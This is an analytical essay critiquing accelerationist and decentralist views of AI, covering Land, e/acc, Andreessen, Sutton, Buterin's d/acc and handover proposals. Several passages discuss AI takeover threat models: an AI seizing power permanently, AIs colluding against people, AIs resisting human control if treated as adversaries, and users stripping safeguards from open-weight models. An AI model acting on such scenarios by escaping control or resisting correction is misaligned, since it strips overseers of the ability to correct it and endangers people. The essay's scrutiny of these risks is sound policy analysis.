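Land is an English philosopher who led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes his main project as a thirty-year study of capitalism, AI and the limits they set on human agency. He summarizes his view in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017).

Land begins with two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because a room is too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry have formed a positive feedback loop, in which firms sell goods, spend the profits on better machines, and so have more to sell. Governments and customs can slow the loop, but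 it has no purpose beyond its own growth, and Land calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master". He adds that the process leaves less and less time to think, and he expects it to be too late to do anything by the time the public begins to debate acceleration.

Land welcomes this for reasons other than human benefit. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes him as saying that he has no interest in human liberation, only in "liberation of the means of production". Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who interprets Land's aim as an attack on human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. On Lê's reading, Land values capitalism because only it can replace humans with an artificial superintelligence.

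In 2013 the writers Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism that would keep the technology but abandon capitalism. Land replied that anything able to keep speeding society up is capital by definition. That reply protects his theory, but a claim that is true by definition can't be used to predict what a government could do. Land is right that competition pushes firms into things that none of them would choose alone. But he gives no way to tell a process that has escaped control from one that people have so far chosen not to slow.

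The word "accelerationist" also has a meaning unrelated to AI. Vincent Lê notes in *The No-Human Future* that security agencies apply it to white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society. He thinks these white supremacists and the technological optimists both misunderstand accelerationism.

### The founding text of e/acc

The optimists' main text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon. Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, before founding Extropic, which designs chips meant to run AI on far less energy. In a podcast posted in July 2026, he told Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, that he wrote the notes in the last two weeks of holiday before the company started. The name e/acc is a response to effective altruism,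 a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has put much of its effort into preventing AI catastrophes. Verdon also said he deliberately took an extreme position, regardless of his own opinions, because social media rewards extremes and he wanted a counterweight.

The notes argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy, or energy available to do work, and turn it into entropy, or disorder. In this view, life is one result of this tendency, and intelligence is a faster version of it. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many agents, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to whichever of them is most useful. The notes conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow and capture more energy.

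In practice this means keeping variety high, letting markets find uses for each new technology, and not regulating any line of development out of existence. The notes also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which they present as a difference from transhumanism. They argue that humans would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared its own offshoots. That is true, but only the winners can make that argument, and the species that lost to their offshoots had no reason to be glad of them.

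In 2026 Hsu asked what Verdon would say to someone who doesn't want human beings to go away. Verdon answered that people who stay exactly as they are will gradually lose out, that others will alter their genes or merge with machines, and that some machines will have no tie to humans. He expects all of this to happen and says he is at peace with it. He would like people and machines to live in symbiosis, so he isn't calling for extinction, but all he offers those who want to remain human is the advice to "accelerate or die".

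### Andreessen's version

The movement's most widely read manifesto is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It lists both Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints" and borrows Land's phrase "the techno-capital machine". Contrary to Land, Andreessen writes that the machine "serves us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He calls people the ultimate resource and wants at least 50 billion of them, on Earth and eventually on other planets. He measures progress by falling prices, higher wages and more human lives, whereas Verdon measures it by energy and intelligence in any form.

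Andreessen's confidence that people will stay in charge rests largely on economics. He cites comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything still gains by buying some things from others, and concludes that a free market will always have jobs for people. But trade can continue under this principle even if wages are too low to cover food and rent, which could happen if machines do the same work for less and compete with people for land and energy. If machines come to do nearly everything better, Andreessen needs another reason to think the techno-capital machine would go on serving people, and the manifesto doesn't give one.

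### What England's inequality proves

Verdon's claim to have physics behind him depends on the work of Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower bound on the heat that anything must produce when it copies itself. The inequality can be written as

ΔS_int + β⟨ΔQ⟩ ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

ΔS_int is the change in the entropy of the system (the replicator and the food around it). ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released into the surroundings each time a replicator copies itself, and β is 1 divided by the temperature in units of energy, so the left side is the total entropy produced. On the right, *g* is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and *δ* is the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact materials it came from.

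The derivation has three steps:

1. The laws governing atoms work equally well backwards. Any microscopic change can therefore happen in reverse, but if it released heat Q, the reverse is less likely by a factor of e^(βQ).
2. Take one bacterium in a flask of food as the start and two bacteria as the end. Averaging over all the microscopic routes between them shows that the total entropy produced is at least the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of going from one bacterium to two divided by the probability of going back.
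3. In a short time τ, those probabilities are about *g*τ and *δ*τ. The τ cancels and leaves *g*/*δ*.

Under the bound, making a copy that forms quickly and rarely breaks down must produce a minimum amount of entropy. In an earlier draft, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years. The bound requires at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts for about 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed by the same reaction would require 16 kilocalories per mole, which England concluded was impossible. He suggested that this might help explain why life began with RNA.

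*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's underlying relation from different assumptions and judged the physics behind his argument credible. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes the particular form with *g* and *δ*. He shows that if the formula held for a population of *n* replicators, the entropy needed per copy would have to be at least ln(*g*/*δ*) + ln *n*. This grows without limit as *n* grows, yet making one copy requires only a finite amount of entropy. He concludes that nothing can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per head.

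Real replicators usually break down into waste, a separate process with its own rate. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* bacteria die per generation. With that rate, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, while England estimates that a dividing bacterium produces about 330 billion. The limit is almost useless to biologists because it is so far below that estimate.

Suppose, though, that the inequality were exactly right. It still would not support the notes, which say that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. There is an exponential in the physics, but it compares a change with its own reversal. To compare two different futures, B and C, that could both follow from a present state A, divide the relation for one by the relation for the other:

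p(A→B) / p(A→C) = e^(β(Q_B − Q_C)) × p(B→A) / p(C→A)

Q_B and Q_C are the heat released on the way to B and C. If B releases more heat, the exponential is large, but the last fraction can be small enough to cancel it, and the theory doesn't fix the size of that fraction. Dry timber would release a lot of heat if it burned, yet a timber roof can last for centuries because nothing ignites it.

The inequality also has no term for intelligence, and a microbe that copies itself without thinking satisfies it. England points out that the atoms do not determine what counts as a copy; an observer, such as a microbiologist counting cells, has to decide. It is hard to find a will of the universe in a quantity that depends on that decision. "Dissipative adaptation", the term the notes use, refers to England's wider hypothesis about how matter driven by outside energy may come to organise itself. The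 2013 inequality does not prove that hypothesis, and neither would show that people ought to help the process along.

In the interview with Hsu, Verdon said that progress follows from the "generalized second law of thermodynamics" and is therefore inevitable. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some scientists consider this law unnecessary because the ordinary accounting of entropy flowing in and out of a system serves the same purpose. Verdon has since shifted his emphasis to maximising persistence, drawing on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and says peer-reviewed papers are on the way. He prefers this goal to happiness because, from the standpoint of physics, suffering is "not even an objective thing". Yet he also tells people to avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way to the future, which does not follow from a theory that gives suffering no weight.

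### The argument from limited knowledge

The practical case for leaving AI alone is much stronger and does not depend on this physics. Andreessen takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people need and what works is scattered among millions of buyers, sellers and engineers, and most of it never reaches a central office. Prices pass some of it on without anyone needing to understand the whole. The e/acc notes add that planners rely on crude models, that reports lose detail as they travel up a hierarchy, and that anyone who corrupts the office at the top controls everything below it. In a varied system, many parties try different things, most mistakes stay small, and other people copy what works.

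The notes use a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher to argue that variety is valuable. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns several types that each grow at a constant rate. As the faster growers become more common, the average growth rate, weighted by how common each type is, rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates. If half of an industry grows at 2% a year and half at 4%, the average rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. With rates of 0% and 6%, the spread is three times as wide and the average rises nine times as fast.

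The mathematics is correct, but it supports less than accelerationists want it to. As the fast growers take over, the variance shrinks towards zero, so competition uses up the variety it depends on. New entrants have to keep restoring that variety, and sometimes a regulator has to stop the winner from buying them all. The theorem is also only about growth. Verdon complains that a morality based on pleasure leads to slot machines and TikTok, but companies built both in competitive markets, where they grew very fast.

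Even so, the argument is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for AI. Nobody in 2020 could have written sensible rules for the agents of 2026, and a licensing office that had tried would probably have forbidden some useful things and missed the dangerous ones. Verdon himself no longer rejects all central control, and said in the podcast interview that some balance is needed. He said central authorities receive so little information that they should use only a few simple controls, as a central bank does when it sets one interest rate. He thinks some regulation of AI might eventually be right, but prefers none until people understand how the technology works.

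### Errors nobody can undo

Trial and error works when a failure ruins only the people responsible for it. A company that builds a bad product goes bankrupt, its rivals learn from it, and the economy carries on. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that seized power permanently, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

The risk of errors like these grows with the number of experimenters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 independent developers has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing such a disaster. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.999^100, or about 90%, over one year, and about 37% over ten years. A single developer with the same odds would have a 99% chance of avoiding it over ten years, but would bring other kinds of danger.

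Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon, saying that people who fear AI would accept as much variety as possible so long as the risk of something going very badly wrong for humans stayed low. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He argued that the best inventions are also extreme and unpredictable events, so cutting off the bad extremes means losing the good ones too, and that a system that never changes eventually breaks. He compared the cautious to people who keep their savings out of the stock market and never grow rich.

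The comparison with investors weakens Verdon's argument. Investors can take risks because they don't stake everything on each one. A bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise gains 20% on average, but someone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. It is also sometimes possible to prevent bad extremes without losing the good ones. Governments restrict who may keep the smallpox virus, for example, while innovation continues in the rest of biology. A few narrow rules against particular catastrophes look rather like the simple central controls that Verdon is now willing to consider.

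His better reply is that control can also be an irreversible error. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would have to reach every country and, he says, "every person in a basement". Whoever enforced it would hold enormous power, and might use a single superhuman AI to manufacture consent and rule permanently. This is a serious objection to putting one authority in charge of all AI, but a much weaker objection to safety rules that leave many developers in business. His other example, an asteroid hitting a civilisation that had stopped advancing, adds little because such impacts are so rare that a delay of decades would barely change the odds.

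Delay also does harm. Andreessen argues that AI will prevent deaths from disease and accidents, and that deaths caused by holding it back are "a form of murder". Those deaths would be irreversible too, but a society that had been too cautious could still change its policy, while one that had been too bold might not survive to do so. Limited knowledge isn't a reason for boldness either, because if civilisation is too complex for anyone to predict what a rule will do, nobody can predict that AI without rules will turn out well. The notes in fact include an appeal for "faith" in the process of adaptation.

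In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but denies that the profit motive alone will lead technology in the right direction. His alternative, d/acc, would speed up defensive technologies first.

### Whether unconscious minds would lose out

A future full of machines that feel nothing would be a disaster by the standards of most successionists. The e/acc notes dismiss this worry in one sentence, claiming without argument or evidence that "zombie" forms of higher intelligence would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones.

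The claim is hard to reconcile with the same text's claim that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. If it does, highly intelligent zombies could never exist, and conscious minds would have none to compete against. England's inequality doesn't support the claim either, because two machines with the same growth, durability and heat satisfy it equally well whether or not either of them feels anything.

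Evolution offers some indirect support for the claim that competition favors consciousness. Brains use a lot of energy, and if animals evolved consciousness, it may have been useful to them. But it could equally be a by-product of how nervous systems work, and a machine might do the same job without it. Energy use might also support the claim, since Verdon observes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and the best AI models need vastly more. However, he expects engineers to narrow that gap within a decade, and his own company exists to do so, without anyone having to make the machines conscious. The claim remains a guess, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to let competition choose humanity's successors.

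### Influence in Washington

"We won, right? At least for now," Verdon said in the podcast interview, meaning that e/acc had kept the United States from over-regulating AI. He said he was aligned with the Trump administration, whose policy he described as leaning towards deregulation. To counter concentrated power, he wants to spread AI widely, including through open-source models and a constitutional right to own computing power. He also holds that people who dwell on AI disaster make it more likely, because the mind steers towards what it imagines. He may be partly right, since some founders of AI laboratories started them out of fear of what others would build. But imagining a disaster can also lead people to guard against it, as when they install smoke alarms.

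Federal policy has moved his way. According to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety on the first day of his second term, and in December 2025 signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws. Vice-President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a Paris summit in February 2025, according to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump’s ear now?*. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, quotes David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, as saying that trying to stop technology "is like ordering the tides to stop". By September, Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, was describing Trump's "accelerationist AI doctrine".

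The administration has been divided over it. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Sacks persuaded Trump in May 2026 to scrap an order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, feared AI-led attacks on banks, and he and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, got Trump to sign a shorter version. In September Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president", and later that month AI companies signed a 308-word voluntary safety pact.

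It is hard to say how much of this is due to e/acc. Andreessen is the clearest link, since he publicly admires Verdon and, as AP notes, now advises Trump on science and technology. But officials cite competition with China and economic growth, and nobody in these accounts appeals to thermodynamics. Some of those urging a light touch also have money at stake, such as Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz wanted access and power all along, and points out that by June the president they had backed was shutting AI down.

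Verdon raised the same episode with Hsu, saying that the government had used Anthropic's most powerful model for warfare against the company's wishes and that the company's other customers could no longer use it. He took this as proof that concentrated AI is dangerous even for those who build it. The episode also complicates the accelerationist claim to have won, because Washington has removed many of the rules meant to make AI safe but is still steering the technology towards its own uses. Smith describes a separate order that tells federal agencies which kinds of AI they may buy, and an analyst quoted by AP put planned American military spending on AI and autonomous systems at $13.5 billion.

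## Decentralised control of AI

Like Verdon, Richard Sutton and Vitalik Buterin fear concentrated control of AI. Both want many parties to hold the technology, so that no government, company or machine can direct the rest, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to the Shanghai government, Sutton thinks people exaggerate the danger and that some organisations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. Buterin thinks a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, and wants people to build defences before one arrives.

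### Sutton's political argument

In May 2025, at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton, Sutton listed ways people want to control AI centrally: letters asking for a pause, efforts to align AI with people's goals, limits on computing power, and appeals to safety. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he found the arguments for these "eerily similar" to arguments for controlling people through speech restrictions, tariffs and sanctions, and that he blamed fear for both. Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, contrasts him with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, his counterparts at Canada's two other AI institutes, who worry that AI could be catastrophic for humanity.

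Two weeks later, in Singapore, Sutton said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) gives his reasons. A central authority may take too much power and abuse it, or slow life down with what he called "sclerotic friction". He also thinks that calls for control make enemies of parties who could have lived in peace. He considers this a serious loss because he sees cooperation as "the source of all that is good in the world".

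Sutton uses "decentralised cooperation" to mean that people or machines pursue different goals and still benefit one another. A baker and a farmer can trade for years without agreeing about politics, and Sutton sees no need for AIs to share people's goals either. He would rather change the world AIs live in than the AIs themselves. He told the Singapore audience that people who grow up where cooperation is irrational will not cooperate, and he wants AIs to find cooperation natural. IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, the Japanese version of an interview with him, warns that AIs will have every reason to resist if people treat them as adversaries, but will learn to live alongside people who raise them in trust.

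Sutton is right that whoever decides which AI is safe gains power over everyone who builds it. But not everything on his list requires a central authority. A worldwide pause does, but a thousand owners could each align their own AI without one. A rule that people adopt out of fear may also still guard against a real danger. Sutton admitted in Edmonton that humans often "suck" at cooperation, which is a problem for a plan that depends on it.

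### When cooperation pays

*Cooperation Is Emergent* (Henry, 2026) applies the result of a 1980 tournament to societies of AIs. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the tournament to see which strategies do best when nobody enforces cooperation. Computer programs met in pairs over many rounds, and in each round both chose whether to cooperate or cheat. The simplest program, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

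An example shows why this works. Suppose two players get 3 points each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, cheating always scores higher. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that the players meet again. A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*) points. A player who always cheats it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating scores higher when *w* is above one half.

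But this assumes that the victim can retaliate. If one player gains so much from the first betrayal that the other never can, cheating brings 5 points in every round. That is worth 5/(1 − *w*), which is more than the 3/(1 − *w*) from cooperating, however often the two expect to meet. Cooperation is therefore rational for AIs only if people, or other AIs, can still punish cheating. Sutton himself forecasts that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power, which is a reason to doubt that people could keep doing so.

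AIs might instead keep one another in check. Sutton gave Patel a reason to expect many minds rather than one. An AI could send out copies of itself to learn about distant places or new subjects and then absorb what they learned, but the returning copies might carry viruses or hidden goals that could corrupt its mind. Henry adds that even identical copies would have reason to trade, since a copy watching the electricity grid cannot forecast the weather at the same time.

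### AIs as citizens

Sutton had defended these ideas in 2023 in a discussion with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, at a conference of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Gillian Hadfield, then the institute's director, moderated. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best and asked who would have the authority to define them. Sutton said that people with different goals manage to live together, so alignment between people and AIs need not be perfect either. He suggested treating some AIs more as citizens than as tools, and thought it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves.

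Agüera y Arcas agreed that it is hard to say who should choose an AI's values. He objected to describing intelligence as a hierarchy in which the smarter dominate the rest, and said the historical record has "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton replied that he too was looking for ways to avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas's historical claim holds only for deliberate extermination, and an AI could destroy people unintentionally, as people have done to many other species.

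Sutton did not want every system to have autonomy, and gave self-driving cars as an example of one that should not. Someone would then have to decide which AIs count as citizens and which as tools, and enforce that decision on owners and machines. In Rifat's account, Sutton did not say who would do this.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin created Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator). Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin about his views on technology, put Ethereum's market value at about $450 billion. Buterin's proposal, d/acc, adapts the name e/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. "Differential" means that people should speed up some technologies ahead of others.

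In his 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin explained why AI makes him more afraid of centralised power than earlier technologies did. Despots used to have limited attention and had to rely on local officials, so opponents always had somewhere to regroup. AI can watch everyone at once. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that the same methods would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, rule a country. Robots would also carry out atrocities that soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to commit.

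He therefore looks for ways to reduce danger without appointing a protector. He argues that when attack is easy, people face constant risk until someone offers to keep them safe and then stays in charge for good. Smaller communities can look after themselves if defence is easy. His examples are Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons, and the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, both of which were protected by mountains. The Eurasian steppe, which he calls the opposite of a utopia of good government, had no such barriers. He favours technologies meant to protect communities as mountains did. However, he selected only a few cases, and Afghanistan suggests that mountains don't guarantee good government.

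| Field | What people need to withstand | Technologies Buterin favours |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Satellite internet, solar power and batteries, tools for living without distant suppliers |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, early detection in wastewater, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and surveillance | Secure chips, software that isolates programs from each other, proofs that reveal nothing beyond the fact proved |
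| Information | Scams and propaganda | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when users of differing politics approve them |

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) uses an imagined outbreak in 2042 to show how this might work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that to 1.5, and 60% of infected people then stay at home or wear masks well enough to infect nobody, each case leads to only 0.6 new ones and the outbreak dies out without anyone having to lock down a city.

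He wants to avoid compulsion because groups without a leader are bad at punishing people. He saw this at Gitcoin Grants, where users' donations determine how a common fund is divided among projects. When he proposed letting users pay to reduce a project's share, many people hated the idea. He observes that mob justice is the usual example of decentralised government going wrong.

AI is harder to classify as defensive or offensive than air filters are. A filter is no use to someone spreading a virus, but a model that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them. Which of them gains depends on who runs the model first and how quickly everyone else installs the fixes. Buterin accepts that some technologies are both defensive and offensive, but says such borderline cases don't discredit the principle, just as borderline cases don't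 discredit freedom.

### If defence comes too late

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that his plan would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that superintelligence might come within six years. He called this the most compelling argument against his essay, and in 2025 he described two measures to gain more time.

One of Buterin's proposals is legal liability. Courts would make people pay for the harm their AI does, starting with users, who decide what it is for, and extending to the companies that build or host it, since users may have no money. He would also hold people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every owner of a power station or laboratory a reason to secure it. But he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster, and he admits that they are largely above the law. The threat of a lawsuit also wouldn't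 deter people from risking a disaster so large that no courts would survive it.

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, with a component that needs a weekly signature from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. If any of the three bodies refused to sign, every machine with the component would stop.

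This is a strong form of joint control. Buterin wants to prevent anyone from dominating, yet in an emergency he would give each of three institutions the power to halt nearly all advanced AI. The power is narrow, since they could stop the machines but not use them, and it would not last. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later, and he calls both measures stopgaps.

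Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026) reported in November that Buterin now considers slowing AI hopeless, and fears that without an alternative, AI safety will end in the supremacy of a few. He has recently criticised "Plan C", under which safety-minded laboratories would pull ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports that he objects that this could breed mistrust even among the safety-minded. He prefers stronger defences everywhere, wider access to open models, and splitting a model's weights among several parties. In a later essay replying to Scott Alexander, he also supports international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

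Splitting a model and publishing it are opposite measures, so Buterin could consistently want both only for different models, or for the same model at different times. Somebody would have to decide which models to split.

### A right to own AI

Verdon proposes private ownership as a remedy for concentrated power. In *Guillaume Verdon*, a Reason interview from late 2024, he discusses a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the part of the American constitution that protects the right to keep and bear arms. He wants AI that matches people across most kinds of work to arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

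One traditional defence of the Second Amendment is that an armed people can resist a tyrant. A similar argument for decentralised AI is that people who own their AI and the computer it runs on do not depend on a company that might cut them off or a government that might watch what they ask. Anthropic's customers did not have this protection when they lost access to its most powerful model.

The analogy with guns also suggests limits. Americans may own rifles, but they have no right to own nuclear weapons, because one owner could destroy a city and other people's weapons would not protect it. Whether an AI system is more like a rifle or a nuclear weapon depends on the balance of attack and defence that Buterin worries about, so a right to own AI cannot settle how powerful an AI people may own. The right also doesn't provide the money to buy AI, and someone with a laptop would be a long way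 behind a government with a data centre.

### What spreads when a company publishes a model

People who want to own an AI rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Once a company publishes them, users can keep their questions private, adapt the model to a local language or a rare disease, and continue using it if the company closes. Researchers can examine the model directly. Users can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

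Buterin thinks the most powerful models will probably be closed ones, which would leave open models some way behind. Even a short lag can matter when progress is fast. If the abilities of the best models doubled every four months, a model three months behind would have about 60% of the leader's ability, and one six months behind about 35%.

A lag helps Buterin's plan because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a model that is equally good at finding them. But defenders can use that time only if they have access to the leading closed models, so for now his plan depends on a few companies agreeing to provide it.

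Publishing a model's weights does not give others the means to train the next one, which takes chips, electricity, data and skilled engineers. If a company stops publishing, its users are left with a model that gradually falls behind. Buterin noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained a leading open model for only $6 million, which suggests that the barrier may be lower than it looks. However, that figure excluded DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, which few groups could have paid for.

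Even running a large model takes more hardware than most people have. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes. Most users of such a model therefore rent space on someone else's machine, and the owner can raise the price or refuse them service. They are better off than customers of a closed model, since they can take the same weights to another host, but they do not have the independence that Verdon wants for them.

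*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. If he succeeds, control of data centres and power stations will matter much less. Buterin's pause would also fail, because it works only while dangerous AI needs industrial hardware.

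### Who enforces the rules

To keep power spread out, someone has to stop a company from buying all its rivals and stop owners from using AI to attack one another. That enforcer must be stronger than anyone it may have to restrain, so it could dominate the rest itself. Having no enforcer doesn't solve the problem, because competition tends to produce winners, and having many independent holders of AI creates other dangers.

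People usually reply by pointing to markets, where millions of firms cooperate without a common plan, as Sutton wants AIs to do. But those firms operate under laws that punish theft and break up monopolies, and the state that enforces those laws is central in the sense he distrusts. He could answer that enforcing a few general rules is different from telling people what to aim for. That distinction is sensible, and most liberals accept it, but it requires judging each safety rule by what it does instead of resisting central control as such. The market analogy is also weaker for AI because courts can discipline a firm only while they are more powerful than it is.

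The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied people who shared resources without a central authority or private ownership. Henry cites her work on mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and on irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, where users made and enforced their own rules for centuries. These users could see when a neighbour took too much water, but AI developers on different continents cannot easily see what their rivals are training. Software can also copy itself, which farmers cannot do.

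Buterin needs a way to fund defences that nobody owns, since a group that gives away a vaccine recipe has little to sell. He has promoted quadratic funding, which rewards broad support. In its basic form, a common fund tops up a project's donations to the square of the sum of their square roots. A project therefore receives $100 if ten people give $1 each, but only $10 if one person gives $10. This means someone who poses as ten donors can turn $10 into $100, and AI makes posing easy. Buterin's answer is to have donors use a digital passport to prove cryptographically that they are unique citizens, without revealing which ones. This protects their privacy but still relies on governments to issue the passports.

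He concedes that quadratic funding often becomes a popularity contest, and that obscure software that everything else depends on gets nothing. In his newer scheme, deep funding, human jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models fill in the thousands of comparisons that the jurors have no time for, and the scheme gives most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'. People therefore set the standard, and no single AI decides how the money is divided. The scheme can divide money well, but someone still has to provide the money.

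Sutton's model for decentralised AI is science. He co-founded the Openmind Research Institute in 2023 to do basic AI research and give all of it away so that, as he said in Singapore, "no country can dominate and control" the results. Scientists do cooperate across borders without a ruler, and any number of people can use the same idea at once, but two laboratories cannot use the same chip at the same time. A better training method, once published, therefore helps the owner of the largest data centre much more than it helps a student. Free publication prevents a monopoly on knowledge but may strengthen one on computing power.

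Another way to limit an enforcer is to divide its power among parts that can restrain each other, as constitutional governments do. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, hopes to do this with AIs. Its *Welcome New Players* argues that even if people could work out what humans value, there is little reason to expect those values to suit minds with other origins. It instead favours cooperation through the division of labour, which does not require the parties to want the same things. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the wider plan as creating a variety of AIs that check one another, like the branches of the American government.

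Bayesian Investor discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that powerful AIs with different goals might cooperate so well that they behave as one. They could follow fair rules among themselves and still act towards people as an unrestrained government. In the United States, the framers of the constitution carefully divided power, but for more than seventy years those divisions did nothing to free people who were enslaved, because they had no vote and no standing in court. Similarly, if AIs come to hold most of the power, checks among them will protect people only if the AIs care what happens to people, or if people have a share in the arrangement that the AIs cannot take away.

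## Handing control to AI systems that share human values

Some people hope to build AI systems that share human values and then give those systems authority over society, because they expect the systems to look after people better than people do. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in the AI industry, calls this view handoverism and defends it in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*.

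Handoverists and successionists can want AI in charge for opposite reasons. A successionist would accept it even if people suffered or died out, an outcome Alexander calls very bad and more or less what AI safety exists to prevent. A handoverist judges an AI government, like any other, by how people fare under it. Proof that machines cannot be conscious would therefore trouble most successionists but not handoverists, who need AIs only to govern well. Handoverism does depend on alignment working, whereas some successionists reject alignment anyway.

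Alexander thinks handing control to AI sounds wrong to people because they have a nationalist picture of the state, in which a nation expresses itself through a leader of its own kind. He prefers the liberal picture, in which the state provides services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. People will let robots collect the rubbish once robots do it better, and he sees no reason to treat a president differently, since a president is also supposed to be a public servant. But a government, unlike the rubbish collectors a city can dismiss, commands the police and could use them to stay in power, so people who hire one need some way to remove it.

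### Alexander's five arrangements

Alexander lists five forms a handover might take, from the weakest to the strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", concerns the armed forces. He argues that democracy survives because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, most of whom believe in democratic rule. Once machines can do both jobs, whoever commands the machines can seize power without persuading anybody. Requiring the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve every order would let any of them block a coup, but he worries that they could also agree to carry one out and share the gains. Requiring 51% of voters to approve each order with private cryptographic keys would make such a conspiracy impossibly large, though he doubts anyone would adopt the system. He would instead align the military AIs to democracy itself, so that they refuse to overthrow it for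 anyone.

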